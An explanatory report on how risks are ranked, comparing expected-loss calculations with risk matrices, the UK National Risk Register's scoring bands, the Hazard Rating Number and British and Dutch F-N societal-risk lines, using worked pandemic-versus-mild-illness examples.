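# Should rare catastrophic risks outrank frequent small ones? The number of people affected as a criterion for ranking risks

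## Likelihood, severity and the number of people affected

Risk ranking is the practice of putting dangers in order, so that governments, companies and charities can decide which to deal with and how much to spend on each. Most methods start from how likely a danger is, how badly it would harm each person affected, and how many people it would affect. The order is obvious when one danger is worse on all three counts, but much less obvious when comparing a severe pandemic, which may not come in a lifetime but could kill hundreds of thousands, with a seasonal illness that leaves millions of people sick in bed every winter, nearly all of whom are well again a week later. Which belongs higher depends partly on the figures, partly on what the list is for, and partly on whether harms to different people can be added together.

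Different fields use the same words differently, so the terms need fixing first. Likelihood is the probability that an event happens within a stated period. The period matters: a 1% chance each year amounts to nearly 10% over a decade and about 40% over fifty years. Severity is how badly the event would harm each person it reaches, and scope is the number of people it would reach. Scope and severity combine into impact, the total harm if the event happens. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by impact, summed over the possible outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ and impacts x₁, x₂, … xₙ, then

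expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

For rare events, the probability in this formula cannot be a simple count of past cases. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which it calibrates with a lottery. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has that a blind draw from 1,000 numbered coupons will give number 632 or lower. A person can have the same confidence about an event that has never occurred. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a similar view in *Existential Risks* (2002). Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time because people had to decide based on what they then knew.

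### A grid of scope and severity

Bostrom's paper also separates scope from severity. He describes the size of a risk by its scope, its intensity (severity, in this report's terms) and its probability. He then sorts risks into six types by scope and intensity, leaving probability to be added separately. An "endurable" harm is one that its victims can recover from or cope with. A "terminal" harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects, as a lifetime prison sentence would.

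| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk, such as human extinction |

(The paper as first published has simply "Death" where Bostrom's later copy has the car crash.)

Moving down the grid or to the right makes a risk worse, other things equal. But the grid doesn't show how to rank a harm that affects many people slightly against one that affects fewer people severely. Thinning ozone, for example, affects more people than a genocide but harms each of them far less. Ranking the two requires a rate of exchange between severity and the number of people affected.

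The same event can also fall into different cells, depending on whose position one takes. Bostrom classes a conventional world war as globally endurable because humanity could recover, but it would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. He defines scope as the size of the group "at risk". If a pandemic threatens a whole country and kills one person in a hundred, that group is a hundred times larger than the group that dies. A calculation can use either number if the severity matches it, counting a certain death for each person in the smaller group or a 1% chance of death for each person in the larger one.

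Official documents define "severity" differently, and their definitions often already include the number of people affected. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) judges the severity of a harm by its gravity, the number of people it affects and how far it can be put right. Any one of these can be enough, so a slight harm to ten million people might qualify as "severe" on numbers alone. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) uses the same three-part definition. Multiplying this kind of severity score by the number of people affected counts those people twice.

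"High impact" has no fixed size either. Pescaroli, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Definitions and Taxonomy for High Impact Low Probability (HILP) and Outlier Events*, removed thresholds such as 1,000 casualties from their definition. The 38 senior practitioners they interviewed agreed that such cut-offs depend too much on context. A thousand deaths, which a large country might see in a bad influenza season, would be a national calamity on a small island.

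### Two hazards in a country of 60 million

Suppose a country of 60 million people faces two hazards. Hazard A is a pandemic that has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year and would kill 600,000 people. Hazard B is a mild, week-long illness that 10 million people catch every year.

A's expected toll is 0.01 × 600,000 = 6,000 deaths a year. Comparing that with an illness that kills nobody requires a common unit, usually the year of healthy life. If each person who dies in the pandemic loses 20 years of life, A's expected loss is 120,000 life-years a year.

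For B, the conversion uses a disability weight, which measures how much health a person loses while in a given condition. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which coordinates the Global Burden of Disease Study, publishes the best-known set. Its *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Disability Weights* (2020) uses a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. At a weight of 0.05, B causes the loss of 10,000,000 × 7/365 × 0.05, or about 9,600, healthy life-years a year.

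So A outranks B by a factor of about 12.5, although it causes no harm in 99 years out of 100. When it strikes, it destroys 12 million life-years, as many as B destroys in 1,250 years. A ranks above B as long as its yearly chance is above about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250.

The weight of 0.05 is open to question. It is close to the 0.051 that *The direct disease burden of COVID-19 in Belgium in 2020 and 2021* applies to people with fever, aches and weakness who have some difficulty with daily activities, a state it labels "mild/moderate". But in the copy of the 2019 weights that epiverse-connect keeps online, 0.051 is the weight for a moderate infection, and a mild one gets only 0.006. The weights also depend on who is surveyed. *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China* reports 0.012 for a mild acute infection and 0.087 for a moderate one, each with a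 wide margin of uncertainty. Using these weights in the example moves the break-even point a long way.

| Weight for a week of illness | Where the weight comes from | Life-years lost to B each year | Yearly chance at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | Mild infection, 2019 global weights | 1,150 | 0.01% (1 in 10,400) |
| 0.012 | Mild infection, Wuhan | 2,300 | 0.02% (1 in 5,200) |
| 0.05 | The example | 9,600 | 0.08% (1 in 1,250) |
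| 0.087 | Moderate infection, Wuhan | 16,700 | 0.14% (1 in 720) |
| 0.133 | Severe infection, 2019 global weights | 25,500 | 0.21% (1 in 470) |

Even if B caused ten million severe infections a year, a pandemic with a 1% yearly chance would stay well ahead. The weight would have to reach about 0.63 before B matched the pandemic. The assumption that B kills nobody looks more innocent but matters nearly as much, because a few deaths can account for most of the burden of a "mild" disease. If one patient in 10,000 died and lost 20 years of life, the deaths would add 20,000 life-years, twice as much as all the fever and lost sleep, and the break-even chance of the pandemic would rise to about 1 in 400.

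The pandemic's probability is harder to determine than the weight, and A's expected loss is directly proportional to it. At 0.1% a year, that loss is 12,000 life-years, slightly more than B's. At 0.01% it is 1,200, an eighth of B's. Experience is a poor guide to the true probability. A country would have a 37% chance of going a century without the pandemic if the yearly probability were 1%, and a 92% chance if it were 0.08%. A hundred years without the pandemic therefore favour the lower figure by only about two and a half to one, which is weak evidence for moving A from far above B to level with it.

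### What a single number leaves out

Some risk analysts criticize expected loss as a measure of risk. Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that would treat a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. They propose defining a risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. An analyst can use this list to draw a curve that shows the chance of exceeding each level of damage. Expected loss is the mean of that curve, and they think the mean alone leaves out too much to represent the whole curve. Paté-Cornell's 2025 paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution also describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

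The mean doesn't show how much each hazard's losses can vary. Over fifty years, B causes the loss of about 480,000 life-years, with very little variation. A will most probably cause no loss in that period (the chance is about 60%), but a single occurrence would cause 25 times B's total loss. A government looking back over a typical half-century would conclude that B had been the bigger problem.

Kaplan and Garrick's approach can also show severity and the number of people affected separately, whereas expected loss combines them. One of their examples, from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel by rail, is a table with numbers of people down the side and radiation doses along the top. Each cell gives the probability that at least that many people receive at least that dose. For a 1,000-mile shipment, the chance that anyone receives at least the smallest dose listed is about 12 in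 a million, and the chance that 1,000 or more people receive at least a million times that dose is about 4 in a billion. An official can see from this table whether the danger is slight exposure for many people or severe exposure for a few.

However, none of this settles how the official should rank two hazards whose curves cross. Somebody has to decide how much the rare, high end of the curve counts against the common, low end. Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results is one way to decide, and it lets everyone see the weights. The sensible response to the criticism is to present the curve alongside the mean.

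### Ranking risks and ranking actions

One risk can outrank another because it is worse, because it needs attention first, or because the next pound spent on it would prevent the most harm. These three rankings often differ. Expected loss has so far been used only to judge which risk is worse.

The United Nations advises a company that cannot deal with every harm at once to begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible, then work down the list until it has dealt with them all. Its guide gives the example of workers who lose their jobs unfairly and may have to move away to find other work, which would make them hard to reinstate. Under the guide, low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority, whereas ranking by expected loss would allow this. If Hazard A had a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, its expected loss would be 120 life-years,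 an eightieth of B's, but its low probability would still not justify moving it down the list. This rule makes some sense for a company deciding which of its own abuses to prevent first, but it would be difficult to apply to a national budget because it sets no probability below which a disaster can be given lower priority.

The OECD is less strict and asks companies to weigh likelihood together with severity. They should monitor both unlikely, grave risks and likely, less serious ones, and respond to whichever they consider more significant at the time. The OECD gives no formula for deciding which is more significant.

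Spending decisions should depend on how much harm the money would prevent, which may not match the ranking of the risks. Suppose, with invented figures again, that £100 million would either cut the probability of A, the pandemic, by a hundredth or prevent a fifth of the cases of B, the mild illness. The first use saves 1,200 expected life-years a year and the second 1,920, so the money should go to B, even though A's expected harm is more than twelve times as great. If the same sum could cut A's probability by a tenth, it would save 12,000 life-years a year and should go to A instead. Since the cheapest measures usually come first, the best use of the next pound may also change as spending goes on, even if the ranking of the risks does not.

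According to the Illinois Municipal Review (1990), the new leaders of the US Environmental Protection Agency were tired of chasing a "chemical of the month" and wanted to put the agency's resources where they would achieve the most. For Davies, whom the magazine interviewed, that meant asking how feasible and costly the fixes were, as well as how risky each problem was.

Lists often mix up how serious a risk is with what can be done about it, without making this explicit. Bostrom calls a risk more serious, other things equal, if human action can change its probability, so his measure of the danger depends partly on whether a remedy exists. Pescaroli and colleagues describe a more worrying version, in which rare, high-impact events often miss the cut-off for action because they are unlikely and expensive to guard against. That may be a sound reason not to fund a particular measure, but it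 doesn't justify recording the risk as small. A planner who does so may never notice when a cheaper measure becomes available.

Expected loss is a simple baseline for judging which risk is worse. A rare catastrophe outranks a frequent mild harm when its yearly probability, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm the mild one does each year. The number of people affected is a multiplier, so a pandemic that would kill twice as many people keeps the same rank at half the probability. In the example, the pandemic ranks well above the mild harm at a probability of 1% a year and below it at 0.05%.

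That result depends on three assumptions that can be disputed, as well as on the figures. The calculation gives the 600,000th death in a single disaster the same weight as a death that occurs on its own. It treats a week of mild illness for each of about 21,000 people as equal to one person's death. It also treats a probability of 0.01 the same whether it comes from centuries of records or from an expert's guess.

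## How risk matrices and official registers rank risks

Many organisations that keep a list of risks rank them with a risk matrix and never calculate an expected loss. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, usually with five levels of each. An official scores a risk's likelihood from 1 (rarest) to 5 (most common), scores its impact in the same way, and places the risk in the matching cell. A rule then turns that cell into a priority. *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), Staffordshire Resilience Forum's grid for one English county, has four classes, from "low" to "critical". Other bodies calculate a number from the two scores, and their choice of formula largely determines how a rare catastrophe ranks against a frequent minor harm.

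### Two councils, two formulas

South Cambridgeshire's council multiplies a risk's likelihood and impact scores and requires active management of any risk that reaches 12. Eight of the 25 cells in the matrix meet that threshold. A rare but extreme risk scores 1 × 5 = 5, and raising its likelihood score to 2 would only bring it to 10. A frequent but trivial risk also scores 5, so the formula ranks the two equally and neither requires active management.

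Warwickshire's council multiplies a risk's likelihood score by its impact score, then adds the impact score again. The rare catastrophe gets 1 × 5 + 5 = 10 and the frequent nuisance 5 × 1 + 1 = 6. This is the same as multiplying impact by the likelihood score plus one, so it doubles the total for a risk with a likelihood score of 1 but adds only a fifth for a risk with a score of 5.

Which formula is better depends on what the scores stand for. If a 5 stands for five times as much as a 1, multiplying the likelihood score by the impact score gives something close to expected loss. On the British government's scales, a 5 stands for several hundred times as much as a 1, so the product is not close to expected loss.

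### The National Risk Register's scales

The National Risk Register is the public version of the government's classified assessment of the most serious dangers facing the UK. The government scores each danger in its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version that remains after officials set aside the highly unlikely ones. Likelihood is the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these bands:

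| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. The introduction published with it, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), lists the likelihood bands unchanged. The death bands are probably unchanged too, though the evidence covers only one of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives up to 200 deaths for a "moderate" impact, which is the 2025 figure for a score of 3.

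Both the likelihood bands and the death bands rise fivefold at each step. If L is the likelihood score and I the impact score, the probability is roughly a × 5^L and the number of deaths roughly b × 5^I, where a and b are constants. Multiplying the two gives

expected deaths ≈ ab × 5^(L + I).

So on these scales expected loss depends on the sum of the scores, not their product. Using a typical value from each band, the table below lists risks along the diagonal of the grid, which all have the same expected number of deaths.

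| Chance in five years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | L + I | L × I | L × I + I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (L = 1) | 2,500 (I = 5) | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5% (L = 2) | 500 (I = 4) | 2.5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 2.5% (L = 3) | 100 (I = 3) | 2.5 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 12.5% (L = 4) | 20 (I = 2) | 2.5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 62.5% (L = 5) | 4 (I = 1) | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The sum is 6 in every row, as it should be. The product is highest in the middle of the grid, so it gives lower scores to both rare catastrophes and frequent minor harms. It can even put risks in the wrong order. A 0.5% chance of 100 deaths scores 2 × 3 = 6, while a 0.1% chance of 2,500 deaths scores 5, although its expected death toll is five times as large.

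Warwickshire's formula would put that pair in the right order (9 against 10), but it ranks frequent minor harms too low. A 62.5% chance of four deaths scores 6, the same as a 0.1% chance of 100 deaths, though the first has 25 times the expected deaths. A council that wants to give priority to catastrophic risks may accept this, but it would do better to add the scores and then state openly how much extra weight it gives to impact.

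The UK government plots risks on a grid, and its published method has no formula for combining the likelihood and impact scores. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that the scales are logarithmic so that very different risks can fit on one chart. Multiplying scores taken from that chart would be a mistake.

Adding scores has limits too, because each band is wide. Two risks in the same cell can differ almost 25-fold in expected deaths, fivefold from the likelihood band and fivefold from the death band. A risk that scores one point higher can therefore have a lower expected toll. For example, a 5% chance of 200 deaths (sum 6) has five times the expected toll of a 1% chance of 201 deaths (sum 7). A risk that scores at least two points higher always has the higher expected toll if neither risk falls in a band without a floor or a ceiling.

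Deaths are one of many indicators the government uses to score impact. The indicators fall under seven headings, which also include essential services, security and the environment. Officials score each heading and combine the results. Each step up the scale multiplies economic cost by ten but deaths by five. If equal scores are supposed to mean equal harm, the implied value of a death therefore doubles at each step. At a score of 1, four deaths match about £4 million, or £1 million each. At a score of 4, 500 deaths match about £4 billion, or £8 million each. Nobody seems to have chosen these values, which follow from the widths of the bands.

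### What the top band hides

The highest death band has no upper limit, and this matters more for catastrophes than the choice of formula. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* sets out the register's 2023 pandemic scenario, in which half the population falls ill, 4% of those with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. That comes to about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. An accident that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as this pandemic. If the scale continued upwards in fivefold bands, the accident would still score 5 and the pandemic would score 9.

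This can reverse the ranking of the two hazards from the earlier example. Hazard A, the pandemic, has a 1% chance each year, or 4.9% over five years, which is just inside the band for a likelihood score of 3. Its 600,000 deaths score 5. If Hazard B, the mild illness, kills one in 10,000 of its 10 million patients, it causes 1,000 deaths a year and scores 5 for likelihood and 4 for deaths.

| Rule | A (pandemic) | B (mild illness) | A, if the death bands carried on |
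|---|---|---|---|
| L + I | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| L × I | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| L × I + I | 20 | 24 | 32 |

All three rules rank the mild illness first, although the pandemic's expected toll is 6,000 deaths a year, against 1,000 for the illness. If more bands are added at the top, all three rank the pandemic first. The mild illness would score even higher on the register's casualty scale, which includes people who fall ill. That scale stops at 2,000, and its published bands count people without grading how ill they are, so ten million people with a week of fever would get the maximum score.

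The scale is easy to extend. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which protects the country from infectious diseases and other health threats, adapted the government's method for its own *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (UKHSA, 2026). Its top death band starts at 5,001, so 1,001 deaths score 4 instead of 5. But the top band still has no upper limit, so UKHSA's coronavirus scenario, with 100,000 deaths in the first year, shares it with an outbreak that kills 6,000. Similarly, its influenza pandemic scenario, which costs £1.9 trillion, gets the same economic score as a loss of a few tens of billions of pounds would.

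UKHSA also comes closest to an official comparison of pandemics and winter illness. One of its scenarios is a bad winter in which influenza, norovirus and other seasonal hazards occur together. UKHSA rates the impact of this scenario as "significant", one step below "catastrophic", and names the influenza and coronavirus pandemics as the two greatest of the 22 risks it assessed. That fits the expected-loss calculation, though UKHSA averages its impact indicators, so the ranking reflects pressure on hospitals and the economy as well as deaths.

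### The 2026 placings

The July 2026 register gives a pandemic an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, which means a 5–25% chance over five years. That is about 1.0–5.6% a year, so Hazard A, at 1%, is just below the government's range. If the 2023 death toll still applies, the expected toll over five years is between 42,000 and 210,000 deaths. The 2026 guide keeps the assumption that half the population falls ill, but the 2023 toll comes from a scenario in which nothing slows the disease, so these expected tolls are closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

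Even the likelihood band is open to argument. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that UKHSA puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25%, one band higher than the register does. UKHSA's own summary gives only a range for all its respiratory risks, from 1–5% to over 25%, which is consistent with that report but doesn't confirm it.

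The pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure share a cell, with a catastrophic impact and a high likelihood, and BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) names them as the most severe risks in the new edition. A year earlier, the water risk was in the lowest impact row, "minor". The UK Government attributes the change to further analysis, which pointed to much larger effects on essential services. Each step on the impact scale is a fivefold increase, so a rise of four steps multiplies the impact by 625. Nothing suggests that the danger itself grew that much in a year, so either one of the scores must have been badly wrong or the two assessments must have covered quite different failures. An error that large matters far more than whether scores are added or multiplied.

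A national power cut is also catastrophic, but the government calls it a low-likelihood risk. Cyber attacks on water companies, data centres and the police have a "moderate" impact and a likelihood score of 4, the same score as a pandemic. They are more likely in any given year, though, because the government judges malicious acts over two years and other risks over five. A 5–25% chance over two years is about 2.5–13% a year, more than double the pandemic's annual range.

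The register also doesn't rank harms that continue year after year. The government limits it to "acute" events that call for an emergency response and assesses "chronic" risks, including AI, by a separate method. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) puts the toll of one chronic risk, antimicrobial resistance, in which germs evolve to survive treatment, at 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. That is over seven times the threshold for the top death band. Over five years the toll would be 38,000, slightly below the bottom of the pandemic's range. The pandemic would probably still rank first, but the margin is small enough that the two risks should be compared, which the grid doesn't allow.

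### Cox's criticism

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. He took expected loss as the true size of a risk and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Most pairs fall in the same class, or in classes whose ranges of expected loss overlap.

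That figure is low partly because matrices often sort everything into a few colours. A grid whose bands each span a factor of five can do much better if its users add the likelihood and impact scores. If risks were spread evenly over the 25 cells and every band had a floor and a ceiling, about 61% of pairs would be at least two points apart, which is enough to guarantee the right order. But the register's end bands are open, so the guarantee doesn't hold for a catastrophe with a tiny probability, which falls in those bands.

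Cox's more striking result concerns risks whose likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that more harmful risks are rarer. Take a two-by-two matrix with likelihood and impact each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above 0.5 and "medium" otherwise. Suppose the likelihood and impact of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 for each is "low" and has an expected loss of 0.14, while a risk with a likelihood of 0.15 and an impact of 0.6 is "medium" but has an expected loss of 0.09. The same reversal occurs whenever a "low" risk is compared with a "medium" one. An official who deals with "medium" risks first will therefore always choose the risk with the smaller expected loss, and would do better choosing at random.

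A negative correlation between likelihood and impact is plausible in real lists of risks, because people tend to have dealt with frequent disasters already and don't bother to write down rare, minor risks. Still, the register doesn't clearly show one. In the 2025 grid, the average likelihood score is 2.7 for the 17 risks of "limited" impact and 3.0 for the 28 of "moderate" impact. These are only two of the five rows, so they can't rule out the pattern among the worst risks, but they give no reason to think that the whole register is worse than random.

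Cox also shows that a consistent matrix cannot use its top colour anywhere in the lowest likelihood column. That column extends down to a probability of zero, so each of its cells contains some risks with almost no expected loss, and a consistent matrix can't rate those above every risk in its bottom class. In the register, the cell for catastrophes with a chance below 0.2% could hold both a 0.1% chance of 840,000 deaths, or 840 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance of 1,001 deaths, or 0.001 expected deaths, so no single colour suits every risk in it. Writing the estimated probability and death toll next to the cell would fix this and take one line per risk.

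Defenders of matrices reply that people use them to discuss and plan for risks, and that planning doesn't require an exact ranking. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* calls the register a planning tool that is not meant to predict events. The government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or power cuts, so the same stockpiles and emergency teams can serve in a flood or an epidemic. For that purpose, knowing that a disaster could overwhelm hospitals may be more useful than knowing whether its chance is 1% or 3%. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from its review of the government's method, lists "Focus on impact" among its principles for good practice.

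This is a reasonable defence of the register as a catalogue of things to prepare for. It works less well for a council that ties action to a score of 12, because there the ranking decides which risks the council acts on. If that council used the register's bands, a 12.5% chance of 100 deaths would score 12 and qualify for action, while a 0.9% chance of 840,000 deaths would score 10 and not qualify, even though its expected death toll is about 600 times higher.

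The defence also weakens when scores guide spending. UKHSA suggests that its impact scores can inform resource allocation, whereas Cox argues that a matrix's categories cannot support effective allocation. Cox's argument is stronger, because a matrix cell doesn't include what a remedy costs or how much harm it would prevent. UKHSA seems aware of this problem. It warns that moving money away from lower-impact diseases could let their impact grow, and a disease's position on the grid cannot show that effect.

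### Rules that count people separately

The matrices described so far include the number of victims in impact. Engineers who assess machinery often use the Hazard Rating Number, a formula Chris Steel proposed in 1990 that treats the number of people at risk as a separate factor. It multiplies that number by three others: the likelihood of an accident, how often people are exposed to the hazard and the worst injury it is likely to cause. Unlike most matrices, the formula puts a figure on the trade-off between severe and minor injuries. A fatal injury scores 15 and a scratch 0.1, so one death counts as much as 150 scratches if the other factors are equal.

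The factor for people rises more slowly than the number of people. In the commonly used version, it is 1 for one or two people, 2 for three to seven, 4 for eight to fifteen, 8 for sixteen to fifty and 12 for any larger group. The scale suits a factory floor, where few machines endanger more than fifty people at once, but it gives a workshop accident that endangers 51 people the same factor as a national disaster that endangers 50,000.

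The other factors can rank a certain scratch above an unlikely death, even when the same number of people are exposed. Suppose that more than fifty people are constantly exposed, which gives 5 for exposure and 12 for numbers. A fatal accident that is "almost impossible" has a likelihood factor of 0.033 and a rating of 0.033 × 5 × 15 × 12, or about 30. A scratch that is certain to happen has a likelihood factor of 15 and a rating of 15 × 5 × 0.1 × 12 = 90. The formula doesn't define "almost impossible" as a probability. Ranking the scratch first may be defensible if the phrase means one chance in a billion, but it is absurd if it means one in a thousand.

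By contrast, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, put the most severe harms first. They use the three-part test described earlier, whose parts they call scale, scope and irremediable character. They supply no factors to multiply, so they don't determine how many minor injuries equal one grave one. A harm to a handful of people can come first if it is grave enough, whereas under the Hazard Rating Number it can do so only if the other factors are high enough to offset the small number of people.

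Likelihood has a smaller role under the principles. It can sensibly decide the order of two harms of similar severity, and it can affect the choice of remedy, since a company would guard differently against a harm expected next month than against one that may never happen. But low probability alone cannot move a severe harm down the list. This rule protects people whose risk might count for little in a matrix, such as a few workers facing a small chance of being killed.

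But a company can't ignore probability. It has to decide which possible harms are realistic enough to list, or an imagined catastrophe that affected everyone on earth would always come first. The British government makes the same kind of decision when it removes "highly unlikely" versions of a risk before scoring the rest. Halving the probability of a catastrophe halves its weight in an expected-loss calculation, but if the probability is close to a cut-off, the same change can remove the catastrophe from the list, even if it had ranked first.

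## Whether deaths in one disaster should count for more than the same deaths spread out

Ranking risks by expected loss gives 600,000 deaths in one pandemic the same weight as 600,000 deaths in separate accidents. Some people disagree and think one huge disaster is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over many years and places, a view risk analysts call catastrophe aversion. If they are right, a rare catastrophe should rank even higher than it would by expected loss alone. The most detailed attempts to turn this view into a rule come from chemical plant regulation, where officials have to decide how many people may live next to a tank of chlorine.

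### Individual risk, societal risk and the F-N curve

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person will die in an accident in a given year. Unlike societal risk, it doesn't take into account how many others would die at the same time. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out that two accidents can pose the same individual risk even if one would harm a single person and the other would kill more than 100.

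Suppose a plant has a major leak about once in 100,000 years, and the leak would kill everyone who lives within a mile. Each neighbour's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, whether there are 20 neighbours or 2,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.0002 a year with 20 neighbours and 0.02 with 2,000. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the main policy statement of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the highest tolerable individual risk for the public at 1 in 10,000 a year. The plant is well within that limit in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would not by itself prevent a town from growing up around it.

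Some companies try to account for the number of people at risk by tightening the limit on individual risk, so that a tolerable risk of 1 in 100,000 for one person becomes 1 in a million for a group of ten. Stanley and colleagues call this a mistake, because the risk a person can tolerate doesn't depend on how many others share it. The number of people at risk therefore needs a separate measure.

The usual graph for such risks is the F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the expected number of accidents a year that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic. For example, a site might have two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years and one that kills 100 people once in 20,000 years. Its curve is level at 0.00105 a year up to N = 10, because both accidents kill at least 10 people. It then drops to 0.00005 and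 stays there up to N = 100, where it ends.

The curve also contains the expected number of deaths. An accident that kills 100 people contributes to F(1), F(2) and every later value up to F(100), so adding up all the values of F counts it 100 times:

expected deaths a year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

For this site the sum is 0.015.

### A British point and a Dutch line

HSE regards a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people there is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study's reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

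A single point doesn't show what to do about an accident that kills 10 people or 500. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, therefore extends the point into a line with a slope of −1, F(N) = 0.01/N. *Flood risk evaluation* describes the Dutch line for a single industrial installation, which has a slope of −2, F(N) = 0.001/N².

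| Deaths (N) | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |

Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* why analysts usually read a slope of −1 as neutral. For a site with only one possible accident, F multiplied by N is the expected number of deaths a year, and that product is the same at every point on a line with this slope. On the British line, it is 0.01 deaths a year whether the accident would kill 10 people or 1,000.

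On the Dutch line, the number of expected deaths allowed each year falls as N rises. The line allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year from an accident that kills 10 people, but only a tenth of that from one that kills 100. Each death in the larger accident therefore counts ten times as much. In general, a slope of −2 makes the weight of each death proportional to the number of people killed in the accident. *Flood risk evaluation* calls this risk averse and attributes it to the public's dislike of large death tolls.

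Weights that grow so fast would outweigh every other figure in a general ranking of risks. They would give each of the pandemic's 600,000 deaths in the earlier example 600,000 times the weight of a death on its own. The pandemic would then rank at least as high as ten million cases of mild illness a year even if its yearly chance were 1 in 750 million. On plain expected loss, the two tie when that chance is 1 in 1,250. HSE warns that even its gentler criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

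Neither country has treated its line as a strict limit. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. The withdrawn guidance told inspectors that policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and that operators should take the cheaper precautions voluntarily.

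The Dutch line was an "orientation value", and *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid* (Post, 2023) lists it alongside a separate duty to account for group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk. On 1 January 2024, a new planning law introduced "attention areas" (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Gezondheid en milieu*, 2023). These areas cover fire, explosion and toxic clouds, and they replace the group-risk test (NIPV, *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*). In a fire area, for example, new buildings need protective measures (IPLO, *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan*). The province of Zuid-Holland, however, keeps group risk and the orientation value in its own policy rules (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*).

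### A safer site can fail where a more dangerous one passes

Two hypothetical sites illustrate the problem with such lines. Site X has one possible accident, which kills 50 people once in 4,000 years. Site Y has many possible accidents, and its curve lies exactly on the British line from N = 1 to N = 1,000, where the curve ends.

| | Site X | Site Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents killing 50 or more | Once in 4,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
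| Accidents killing 100 or more | Never | Once in 10,000 years |
| Accidents killing 1,000 | Never | Once in 100,000 years |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.0125 | 0.075 |
| Result under F(N) = 0.01/N | Fails | Just passes |

Site Y's expected deaths are 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 a year. HSE's guidance to inspectors gives a limit of 75,000 for expected deaths but doesn't state the unit. The two figures agree if the unit is deaths per million years. Site X therefore fails even though its expected deaths are a sixth of those at Site Y, which passes.

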